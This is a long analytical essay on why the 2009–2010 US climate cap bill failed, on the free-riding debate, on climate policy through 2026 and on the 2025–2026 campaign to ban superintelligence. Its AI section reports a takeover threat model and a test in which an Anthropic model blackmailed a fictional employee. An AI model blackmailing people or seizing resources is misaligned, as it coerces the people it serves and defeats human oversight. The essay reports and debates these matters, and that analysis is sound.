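In the last weeks, Health Care for America Now gave up its demand for a public insurance plan and kept campaigning for the rest of the law. After Brown's election frightened Democrats, its local groups pressed House members to vote yes and senators to complete the legislation through reconciliation. But when the climate bill was in trouble that spring, the groups to the left of USCAP were either doing nothing for it or opposing it.

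Skocpol also argues that USCAP's structure weakened its environmental members. The companies could leave and lobby through their trade associations, but the environmental groups needed a law, so they kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets to hold the partnership together.

The evidence that Health Care for America Now was decisive in passing health reform is fairly weak. Skocpol's account of the group relies on a book by the man who ran it and an evaluation prepared for Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation that had given it $27 million. People involved in the Senate's work on health reform dismissed the group's efforts when she and the political scientist Lawrence Jacobs interviewed them. Skocpol thinks they probably owed the group more than they realized. She may be right, but Democrats also had a strong reason to finish, since nearly all of them had already voted for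 a health bill and, if they had stopped, would have faced voters without having passed a law. Most Senate Democrats, by contrast, had never voted on the climate bill.

Building the same kind of coalition for a cap would also have been hard. Unions were the core of the health campaign, and Skocpol concedes that unions with members in coal and oil might side with their employers. A family that loses its insurance can see what it would gain from a health law, but the benefits of a cap would have been spread over the whole world and the rest of the century. She suggests making up for this by sending households money. The bill that Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced in December 2009 would have sent a family of four about $1,100 a year from the sale of permits, before counting higher energy costs. Skocpol does not claim it could have passed in 2010, and it gave coal-state senators little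 reason to vote for it.

McKibben replied to Skocpol in Grist. By then he had spent several years building the kind of movement she wanted, and he mostly agreed with her. He thought the insiders' lobbying had been worth trying, since that approach had produced most environmental change in recent decades. But in his view the fossil fuel companies had too much money at stake, and environmental lobbyists went into senators' offices "walking naked", with no power to reward or punish the senators.

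McKibben disagreed with Skocpol about the value of compromise. Skocpol faults the groups to the left of USCAP for never asking whether they should have helped pass a basic law and then worked to strengthen it. McKibben answered that a partial law helps in health care, because some people gain insurance, but that it is much less clear that a weak climate law would help, because the climate responds only to emissions. His argument doesn't directly explain the missing votes, but it helps explain why so few activists fought for the bill, since people who doubt that a law will work are unlikely to go to town halls to defend it.

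### The Republicans

No Republican senator voted for health reform in the end, and none would support a cap. Skocpol blames Republican leaders who had decided to refuse cooperation, and the Tea Party, which kept the party from backing down. She and Vanessa Williamson counted about 900 local Tea Party groups. In the 2010 primaries, these activists and wealthy conservative donors helped defeat Republicans they thought too moderate. Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the climate bill, lost a Senate primary in Delaware that he had seemed certain to win.

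The Tea Party can explain only part of the bill's failure. Castle lost in September, two months after Reid had given up on a cap, and McCain had been voting against environmental measures since 2007, two years before the first protests. So Republican senators had already been withdrawing their support for some time, and the Tea Party made it much harder for any of them to return to it.

Grist's Roberts agrees with Skocpol that the party's move to the right was the main reason for the failure, but he thinks she is too hard on USCAP for missing it. When the bargaining began in 2006 and 2007, many people in the center and on the left believed that an era of hard-right politics was ending. That belief is a better excuse for USCAP's original plan than for keeping to it through 2009.

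### Sixty votes and the coal states

Republican opposition stopped the cap but not health reform because the Democrats could pass health reform alone. All 60 members of their Senate caucus voted for it in December 2009. They would not all have voted for a cap. Skocpol writes that everyone knew from the start that Democrats from states that produced coal or oil, or got their electricity from coal, would vote against one.

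Carbon and the costs of a cap were unevenly distributed among the states. In the House, Democrats from states that depended on coal were more than twice as likely as other Democrats to oppose the bill. This division mattered more in the Senate, where each state has two votes whatever its population. About ten Democrats had voted against the 2003 bill, and ten had written in 2008 that they could not support the next one. If ten had defected from the caucus of 59 that remained after Brown's election, the sponsors would have needed eleven Republicans to reach 60 votes. Only six Republicans had voted for a cap in 2003, and even Kerry's hopeful list in April 2010 had only five names.

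Without the filibuster, the vote would have been very close. Fifty senators and the vice president could have passed the bill, so the Democrats could have lost nine members and still won without any Republicans. Some evidence supports Roberts's view that the bill would have passed. Fifty-three senators voted in June 2010 to let EPA keep its authority over greenhouse gases, and one or two Republicans might have supported a bill that was going to pass anyway. But Clinton's energy tax had failed in 1993 without a filibuster.

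The 60-vote hurdle was also partly the Democrats' choice, because 26 of them had voted against using reconciliation to pass a cap with a simple majority. Many of these senators came from the states that would have paid the most for a cap, and reconciliation would have helped only if they had allowed it. The filibuster and opposition from coal states are therefore not really separate explanations.

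Skocpol adds that USCAP misjudged how Congress works. In many parliamentary countries, the governing party will pass a bargain struck by business, labor and campaigners. American legislators answer to their own states and districts, and they insist on rewriting proposals that outsiders bring them. Bill Clinton's health plan failed this way after about 500 representatives of organized interests spent months on it in private. She finds it more surprising that the climate bill passed the House than that it failed in the Senate, and she credits its passage to Nancy Pelosi's unusual control over House Democrats.

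### What public awareness could still do

Public awareness probably helped put an emissions cap on the political agenda. By 2007 all three leading Democratic presidential candidates had cap-and-trade plans, as Grist's Roberts recalls, and so did McCain. Public worry about warming was at its peak. No one can say how much of this was due to *An Inconvenient Truth*, but politicians choosing a platform in 2007 had good reason to think voters cared about the issue.

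It did much less for the bill. The Senate's vote in June 2008 came about a year after concern peaked and still fell short of 60. McCain had moved away from environmental measures in 2007, when concern was highest, because he needed conservative votes in the Republican primaries. National polls also count people in every state equally, while each state has two senators regardless of population. If every adult in California and New York had started to worry a great deal about warming, the national figures would have jumped, but the cap would have gained no votes because all four senators from those states already supported one.

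Roberts distinguishes broad support from intense support. Large majorities have told pollsters that they favor some gun control measures, but the National Rifle Association usually wins because its members, though fewer, vote on the issue. Similarly, most Americans supported clean energy in the abstract but few acted on it, while opponents of a cap turned up at town halls and voted in primaries.

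The campaign for the bill spent most of its outreach money on trying to raise public support in the polls. In the summer of 2008, at a retreat for supporters of a cap, the Environmental Defense Fund's communications director reported that people cared more about jobs, gas prices and their families than about the climate. Skocpol calls this "an expensive rendering of the obvious" and complains that nobody there seems to have concluded that the policy itself should address those worries. Instead, the campaign's advertisements promised unspecified green jobs and energy independence. In May 2009, a month before the House voted, only 24 percent of the people Rasmussen polled said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents described it more simply, as a new tax on every family.

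## Climate policy after 2010 and the dispute over free riding

Nearly all the explanations Americans gave for the bill's failure were about American politics. Many economists would instead start with free riding, which they have long blamed for weak climate policy everywhere.

### A cut that costs 3

In a simple example, each of ten countries can make one emissions cut, which costs that country 3 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2. If all ten cut, each gets benefits of 10 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 7. If only nine cut, they gain 6 each, and the country that stays out gains 9.

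| Other countries that cut | Gain if this country cuts | Gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Cutting emissions costs a country 3 and brings it a benefit of only 1, so it is better off by 2 if it doesn't cut, however many others do. If every government reasons this way, nobody cuts and nobody gains, although each country would have gained 7 if all had cut.

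The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a passage Hannam (2013) quoted in a lecture on climate policy, Olson wrote that without coercion or some other special device, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". He made an exception for very small groups. Four of the ten countries could agree to cut and gain 1 each, though the other six would gain 4 each. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, doubt that a small group could do this for the climate, since the two largest emitters, China and the United States, together produce only about a third of the world's net emissions.

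Countries can promise one another to cut emissions, but there is no world government to enforce those promises. If one country breaks its promise, the others can retaliate by cutting less themselves, but this also hurts the countries that kept theirs. In 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would penalize only the countries that did not join. Members would agree on a carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from nonmembers.

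Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.3. If nine of the ten countries are members, the last one gains 6.3 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it joins. With only three members, an outsider gains 2.1 by staying out and 1 by joining. In this example no country has a reason to join until the club has seven members, so several large economies would have to start it together. Nordhaus simulated clubs with real trade and emissions data and found that without tariffs no stable group of countries did more than the minimum, while small tariffs could hold together a large group making deep cuts. The proposal depends on outsiders accepting the tariff without starting a trade war.

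The European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods in January 2026. The charge is milder than Nordhaus's plan because it depends on the product and not on whether the exporting country has joined a climate club. The border provision in the House bill of 2009 was similar.

### The challenge from domestic politics

The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2018; final version published 2020) dispute in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that free riding explains much of climate policy. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found the evidence for the free-rider model weak given its influence. They think the model predicts that governments will match each other's policies and will do little without an agreement to limit free riding, and that the record supports neither prediction. For example, the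 European Union, Japan and Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol even after George W. Bush rejected it. According to BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger think diplomats may have worried too much about cheaters.

Aklin and Mildenberger argue that conflict within each country explains its climate policy. A carbon price hurts coal companies and their workers and helps the makers of wind turbines, and a government's policy depends on which side has more influence over it. Companies that expected to lose from the House bill lobbied against it, which fits this explanation well.

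Canada's later conduct could support either side. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave Kyoto, and the environment minister made a free-rider argument, saying that the treaty could not work without the United States and China. But Canada had missed its target by a wide margin, and the governing party's strongest support was in Alberta, which produces most of the country's oil. The government may have complained about free riders while doing what its supporters wanted anyway, as Bush did when he cited the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

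Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither of the two predictions, so Aklin and Mildenberger's tests do not show whether free riding matters. For each of the ten countries, for example, staying out is better by 2 whatever the others do, so a government that follows its own interest has no reason to match anyone. Matching makes sense only if countries deal with each other repeatedly and can threaten to stop cooperating.

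Governments that free ride may still make some emissions cuts. Suppose each of ten countries can make three cuts, costing 0.5, 3 and 8, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 1. Each government will make the cheapest cut without an agreement, because its own benefit exceeds the cost. It won't make the other two, although the world as a whole would gain from them, since each brings total benefits of 10. The model therefore predicts that governments will do too little, and some action by a government on its own is consistent with that prediction.

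Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, but their point also makes the free-rider model harder to support. If the model is compatible with countries matching or not matching each other's efforts, and with some action as well as none, the history of climate policy can do little to confirm it.

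One of the model's predictions is easier to check. Other things being equal, a country with a larger share of the world's people should do more, because it keeps a larger share of the benefits of its own cuts. Yet Sweden, with about one in 800 of the world's people, has one of the highest carbon taxes anywhere, while the United States, with about one in 25, has no national carbon price. Other things are not equal, since Sweden gets most of its electricity from dams and nuclear plants and has almost no coal or oil industry. But that is a difference in domestic interests, which is what Aklin and Mildenberger would point to.

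Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, also questions the diagnosis, arguing that cutting emissions often benefits the country that does it and that early cuts can make later ones cheaper. Suppose a cut costs a country 3 and brings it a climate benefit of 1, so that cutting alone means a loss of 2. If closing a coal plant also gives the country cleaner air worth 2.5, it gains 0.5 instead. Or suppose each cut makes the next country's cut cheaper by 0.3, as happens when factories learn to make better solar panels. Once seven countries have cut, the eighth pays only 0.9 and gains even if no other country follows. A treaty would then be most useful for helping early countries make their cuts, and punishing late ones would matter less.

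### Whether voters wait for other countries

Voters in a democracy might cause free riding if they refuse to pay for emissions cuts until foreigners pay too. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, looked for this attitude in 26 countries. A 2009 survey in the United States and 12 European countries asked whether people's own side should do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79 percent chose the first answer, and among Americans 76 percent did. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 percent thought their country should act whether or not governments reached an agreement in Copenhagen.

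People can easily tell an interviewer that they are willing to act alone on climate change. Tingley and Tomz found that those who expected climate action to raise energy prices were at least as willing as those who didn't. This makes the answers more credible, but people might be less willing once they had to pay the higher bills.

They also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, how much fossil fuel the United States should use in each of five situations, from a large increase in the rest of the world's use to a large decrease. They scored the answers from –100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 when other countries kept to their current level, 64 when they cut a little and above 70 when they cut a lot. It did not fall when other countries burned more. Just over half the respondents gave the same answer in all five situations, and 23 percent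 consistently followed the other countries' example. Another 5 percent did the opposite, often because they wanted to make up for other countries' pollution.

This sample was more Democratic than the country, but Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to give the same answer whatever other countries did. Among these respondents, about five in six Democrats wanted a large cut, while the most common answer among Republicans was to keep using as much as now.

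When Tingley and Tomz described a country that had broken a promise about its emissions, only 3 percent of respondents thought the United States should burn more fuel in response, but 37 percent would cut off trade with the country. That share rose to 51 percent if the country had signed a treaty. So there was some support for trade penalties like Nordhaus's, although respondents were not told what losing the trade would cost Americans.

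Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer tested the same idea after the 2015 Paris climate agreement by surveying about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), they report that people cared a good deal about what other countries contributed. But when they randomly varied what they told respondents about other countries' behavior, news of broken promises seemed unlikely to turn people against the agreement.

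Other experiments suggest that international cooperation raises support for climate policy. According to the University of Cologne's *Public more likely to support climate action if other countries commit*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout found that people approved more of costly climate policies when several countries adopted them together, because the policies then seemed fairer and more effective. In surveys, 53 percent approved of a carbon tax that their own country would introduce alone, and approval was 11 percent higher if other major economies introduced one too. Tingley's *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019) reports that American support for emissions controls was much higher in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris agreement, although the agreement's targets are voluntary. Conditional promises may not help, since Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger,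 in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, found in experiments in ten major emitting countries that a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Some people want their own country to do more when others act, but few want it to do less when others fail to act. However, the results all come from hypothetical questions, and a minority that insists on reciprocity can still decide a close Senate vote. Tingley and Tomz asked in a note why governments do so little if most people want them to act alone. They suggested that interest groups might be blocking action, or that leaders might be holding back to get concessions from other countries.

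### Copenhagen and Paris

Governments went to Copenhagen in December 2009 hoping to agree on a binding successor to Kyoto. Obama could offer only the 17 percent emissions cut in the House bill, because the Senate had passed nothing. On the last day, he and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord, which the conference "took note of" without adopting. Under the accord, countries would aim to keep warming below two degrees Celsius and would list their own nonbinding targets.

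That result fits the free-rider model, since each large emitter refused to be bound. It also fits Aklin and Mildenberger's account, because Obama could not promise a policy that the coal states would keep the Senate from passing. Later events fit their account better. Reid gave up on the cap in July 2010, and if other governments had been matching American policy, they should have withdrawn their own targets. Instead, they wrote the voluntary targets into a formal United Nations decision at a conference in Cancún that December. The United States met its 17 percent target in 2020 without a cap, though only with the help of the pandemic, which reduced driving.

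Obama turned from Congress to the EPA, which issued limits on carbon dioxide from power plants in August 2015. The Supreme Court suspended them the following February, and they never took effect. In December 2015, nearly every country agreed in Paris to submit a national pledge and strengthen it every five years. The targets in these pledges are not legally binding, so Obama could join the agreement without Senate approval.

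Both theories help to explain the Paris Agreement. Governments chose their own targets because they would not have accepted targets from anyone else, and the targets were modest. Even if every country met its pledge, the world would warm by more than two degrees, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *International Climate Policy and the Collective Action Problem*. Keohane and Victor call this shallow coordination, as opposed to the deep cooperation they think the problem requires. Free riding would lead each government to make its cheap cuts and leave the expensive ones.

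But no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement during Donald Trump's first term, after he announced in 2017 that it would withdraw. In September 2020, weeks before the withdrawal took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060. Wallace-Wells, in *Why Paris Agreement Matters*, calls this a dramatic acceleration that appeared to bring the two-degree goal "back from the brink of impossibility". Paris may not have been the main reason for the promise, since China also had a large solar industry that stood to gain. Promising cuts is easier than making them, and the credibility of a promise seems to depend on domestic politics too. In a study described in Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, experts saw countries with high-quality political institutions as the most able to keep their pledges.

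### Subsidies instead of a cap

In August 2022 the United States passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act. It set aside roughly $370 billion over ten years for energy and climate, mostly in tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and low-carbon factories. It didn't cap emissions, and the only price it put on them was a fee on some methane leaks. The Senate passed it through budget reconciliation by 51 to 50, with every Republican opposed and Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie.

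With no votes to spare, the Democrats needed Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the kind of coal-state senator the cap's sponsors had never won over. In his first Senate campaign, in 2010, Manchin ran an advertisement that showed him firing a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. In 2021 he blocked a plan to pay utilities for adding clean power and fine those that added too little. He accepted the tax credits after Democrats agreed to offer more federal land and water for oil and gas drilling.

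The law reversed the politics of a cap, which has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A company that builds a battery factory knows exactly what it will receive from a tax credit, while the cost is spread over all taxpayers. The law also lacked the price increases that the Congressional Budget Office had thought essential to a cap's success, which is probably a large part of why Manchin could vote for it.

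Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act 25 years after the Byrd-Hagel vote. It is hard to see the law as a victory over free riding, because it did not depend on other countries acting. But lawmakers also kept many of the benefits at home. Buyers could get the credit for a new electric car only if it was assembled in North America, which annoyed European governments. People overseas would still benefit from a cooler climate without contributing, but they would not get the factory jobs. This is close to Hale's argument, though Aklin and Mildenberger could equally argue that Democrats were creating new winners who would defend the law.

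### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Those who gained from the Inflation Reduction Act defended it only in part. Trump returned to office in January 2025. That March, 21 House Republicans, many from districts with new clean energy projects, signed a letter supporting the energy tax credits. Nearly all of them voted in July for the budget law that cut the credits back. The Senate passed this law 51 to 50 through reconciliation, as it had the Inflation Reduction Act. The new law ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and phased out those for new wind and solar farms years early. Credits for nuclear power and carbon capture, which both had Republican supporters, largely survived. Domestic interests seem to have decided which credits survived, but the companies that had gained from the wind and solar credits could not save them.

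Trump also ordered the country out of the Paris agreement on his first day back, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he announced that it would leave the underlying 1992 treaty as well. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions from cars and power plants had rested on that finding, and opponents of the repeal went to court. The Pew Research Center report *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) also lists weaker standards for fuel efficiency and power plant emissions among the changes.

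None of these steps needed 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats had used reconciliation, regulation and a president's signature to get around the filibuster, and Republicans could undo the results by the same means. A cap passed with 60 votes in 2010 might have lasted longer, since a repeal would also have faced a filibuster. Even then, a later Congress could probably have used reconciliation to stop the sale of allowances.

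The reversals are the best evidence for the domestic explanation. The world gained as much from a cut in American emissions in 2025 as it had in 2022, and the United States kept about the same share of that gain. The country's reasons to free ride had hardly changed, but its policy changed almost completely after one election. Trump did complain that the Paris agreement was unfair to Americans and easy on China, but Biden knew about China's emissions when he rejoined the agreement in 2021. Free riding may still explain why governments of both parties, and most governments abroad, have done less than the problem seems to call for.

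### Opinion in 2026

Public concern about global warming was high at the time. In March 2026 Gallup found that 44 percent of Americans worried a great deal about it, close to the record of 46 percent in 2020 and three points above the 2007 peak, when supporters of a cap had been hopeful. Among Republicans the figure was 6 percent, the lowest Gallup had recorded. The members of Congress who cut back the credits therefore had very few such voters in their own party to answer to.

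In the same poll, 82 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans said that the effects of warming had already begun. The gap was 54 points, compared with 41 in 2010, although the older figures group independents with the party they lean towards and so may not be exactly comparable. Ninety percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. Seventy-one percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats thought the news exaggerated the problem.

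Gallup suggested that the policy reversals might be one reason concern was so high. If so, the concern was partly a response to the reversals, which would help explain why it did not prevent them.

Pew surveyed 3,524 adults that month, and Kennedy and Pula found that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party, thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points every time Pew has asked since 2018. Sixty-three percent of Democrats called climate change a very big problem for the country, compared with 14 percent of Republicans. But 54 percent of Republicans supported American participation in international efforts against climate change, two months after their president took the country out of the Paris Agreement. They probably did not hold this view strongly, so a Republican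 president risked little by ignoring it.

Sixty-two percent of Americans said that countries together would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points from 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Among Democrats the share rose from 51 to 69 percent. Yet a larger share of Democrats wanted more from their own government than had under Biden, although this pessimism should have made them less willing to act if voters were free riders.

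The age gap among Republicans may matter more in the long run. Forty-eight percent of those under 30 thought the government was doing too little, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over. Pew has found similar gaps in earlier surveys, so it is hard to know whether young Republicans will keep these views as they age. Most voters were not thinking about climate in an election year that Insurance Journal described as dominated by high prices, conflict in the Middle East and AI.

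## The same obstacles in the campaign to ban superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Some people who worried about AI in 2026 wanted governments to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work. No company claims to have built one, but several say they are trying.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Engineers make an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it gives good answers, rather than by writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers what a more capable system would aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would almost certainly end up with aims nobody intended,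 and would take land, energy and materials that people need to live. If it could also outwit everyone who tried to stop it, they argue, everyone would die.

### What the campaign asks for

McKibben asked for immediate cuts in fossil fuel use but gave no method of enforcing them. Yudkowsky and Soares put a draft treaty on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article I, each country would promise not to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, each country would also have to forbid activities that "materially advance" toward it.

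Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, wrote a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing anyone could use to train an AI and would ban some research outright. People would keep the AI applications they have now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. The version in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has fifteen articles, the first modeled on the opening article of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

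In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a much shorter demand. The institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants the strictest version. His bill, described in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The government could break up companies that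 violated the law, and courts could send their executives to prison for decades. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027.

Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares can ask a senator for something specific, which readers of the climate books could not. But the Senate's rules hinder a ban even more than they hindered a cap. Sanders's bill would need 60 votes and then Trump's signature. A ban, unlike a cap, raises no revenue, so the Byrd rule would probably keep it out of reconciliation. A treaty would need as many as 67 votes. A president could join an agreement without the Senate, as Obama joined the Paris Agreement, but the next president could leave it.

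### The film

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, has made the comparison with climate most directly. He appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in American theaters on March 27, 2026. In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday, he said he hoped the film would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. He also called the danger "unlike climate change", because everyone would face it within a few years.

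Harris thought that if 99 percent of people understood the basics, they would object to where AI was heading. McKibben expected much the same of his readers in 1989. But Harris also wants a movement, which McKibben took nearly two decades to start building. In *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, Harris's group, the Center for Humane Technology, asked people to see the film with friends, use a discussion guide and join The Human Movement. The group named no bill or treaty, so in this respect the film was like Gore's.

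The film took in about $1.3 million in theaters. Even at $10 a ticket, that is 130,000 people, compared with nearly four million for *An Inconvenient Truth*.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes about what she considers AI panic, took Harris's comparison as "a glaring warning sign". Her Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accused the directors of letting people who predict extinction speak unchallenged. Her best example is an experiment in which a model from the AI company Anthropic blackmailed a fictional employee. An interviewee says in the film that the model learned to do this on its own, but according to Weiss-Blatt, the researchers put it under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got that result. An engineered test can still show what a model can do, but viewers needed to know that the researchers had engineered it.

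She is less convincing when she disputes another interviewee's claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She says that consumer protection, discrimination and privacy laws already apply to AI. They do, but they mostly govern how companies use AI, not whether they may build a more powerful one. As with Gore's film, opponents can point to the errors without answering the main argument.

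Harris's movement is small so far. In November 2026 about 150 people protested outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, a Greek report based on Agence France-Presse. The organizers had announced similar protests in about 20 cities. Skocpol thought that USCAP failed partly because it had no organized public behind it, and the campaign for a ban has hardly begun to build one.

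### The companies

Companies had organized against climate limits within a year of Hansen's testimony, and investors in AI organized even faster. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025, a month before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

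A second network, Public First, has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It supports stronger safeguards but does not campaign for a ban. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. No large committee represented voters who thought nobody should build superintelligence.

The networks' biggest fight was in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future defeated Bores, but its spending probably did little to change how the seat's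 representative will vote on AI.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Those win rates are a poor measure of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC raised its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who were almost certain to win. The super PAC's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also put much of its money into safe seats. The most its allies spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

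Voters' dislike of AI money does not explain all these defeats, since Democrats won nearly everywhere that night and many Republicans lost without any help from the AI industry. The donors' actions before the election are better evidence that the money had become a liability. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks were changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. By October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general elections and still had $34 million. Brockman had canceled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

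A smaller budget could still be enough to stop a law. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Meng and Rode found that lobbying by the losers from the House climate bill did more per dollar than lobbying by the winners, and opponents of an AI law would have the same advantage. They would also have more to lose, because a carbon cap would have made some companies less valuable, while a ban would forbid the product that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for. None of the money in 2026 was spent on defeating a ban, because a ban had no real chance of passing. The companies and their investors would presumably spend much more if it did.

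### Is "pacing" a new USCAP?

Some of the same companies say they want to go more slowly. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies and cooperation among governments. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

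This resembles USCAP in two ways. The companies that would have to obey a law are helping to describe it, and they have a commercial reason to prefer rules they helped write. A company can also be on both sides. Some USCAP members belonged to trade associations that lobbied against the climate bill, and OpenAI's chief executive called for pacing while its president was a leading donor to the network that opposes regulation.

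Unlike the Global Climate Coalition's members, who cut a section rejecting the skeptics' theories from their own expert's draft, AI executives describe the danger in public. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a self-improving AI. Campaigners therefore do not have to prove that the industry knows about the risk, but they do have to explain why people who believe in the risk keep building. The executives' ready answer is that a less careful rival would build the technology otherwise.

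But "pacing" is much further from a ban than USCAP's blueprint was from a cap. USCAP's members agreed to a specific law with dates and percentages, and environmentalists and companies disagreed mainly about how strict it should be. OpenAI has talked about gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety methods improve, while Sanders wants a permanent limit. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded that calls for pacing were welcome but that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

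The sponsors of the climate bill could also win support by giving out free allowances. Supporters of a ban have nothing similar to offer, except perhaps permission to keep selling today's systems, which the MIRI plan would allow. DuPont accepted the ozone treaty once it had other chemicals to sell, and an AI company that made enough money from existing products might likewise accept a ban. This seems unlikely while the companies' valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs.

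### The parties

In 1998 Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup almost identical answers about whether warming had begun. The parties' views on AI were also similar in 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about its growing use. The October 2025 statement drew support from political opponents, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

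NDTV Profit cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. The published figure covers all voters, but if Democratic voters were 55 percent of the electorate and every one of them agreed, more than a quarter of the others must have agreed too. Worry about climate change was not that common among Republicans, at least by the time Congress voted on the climate bill.

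Politicians have started to split by party, however, and on climate the politicians split first. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats describe the election as a mandate to take on the AI industry. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants the new Democratic majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Edward Markey, who co-wrote the 2009 climate bill and is now a senator, promised the industry many subpoenas. Sanders and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, have called most loudly in Congress for a ban.

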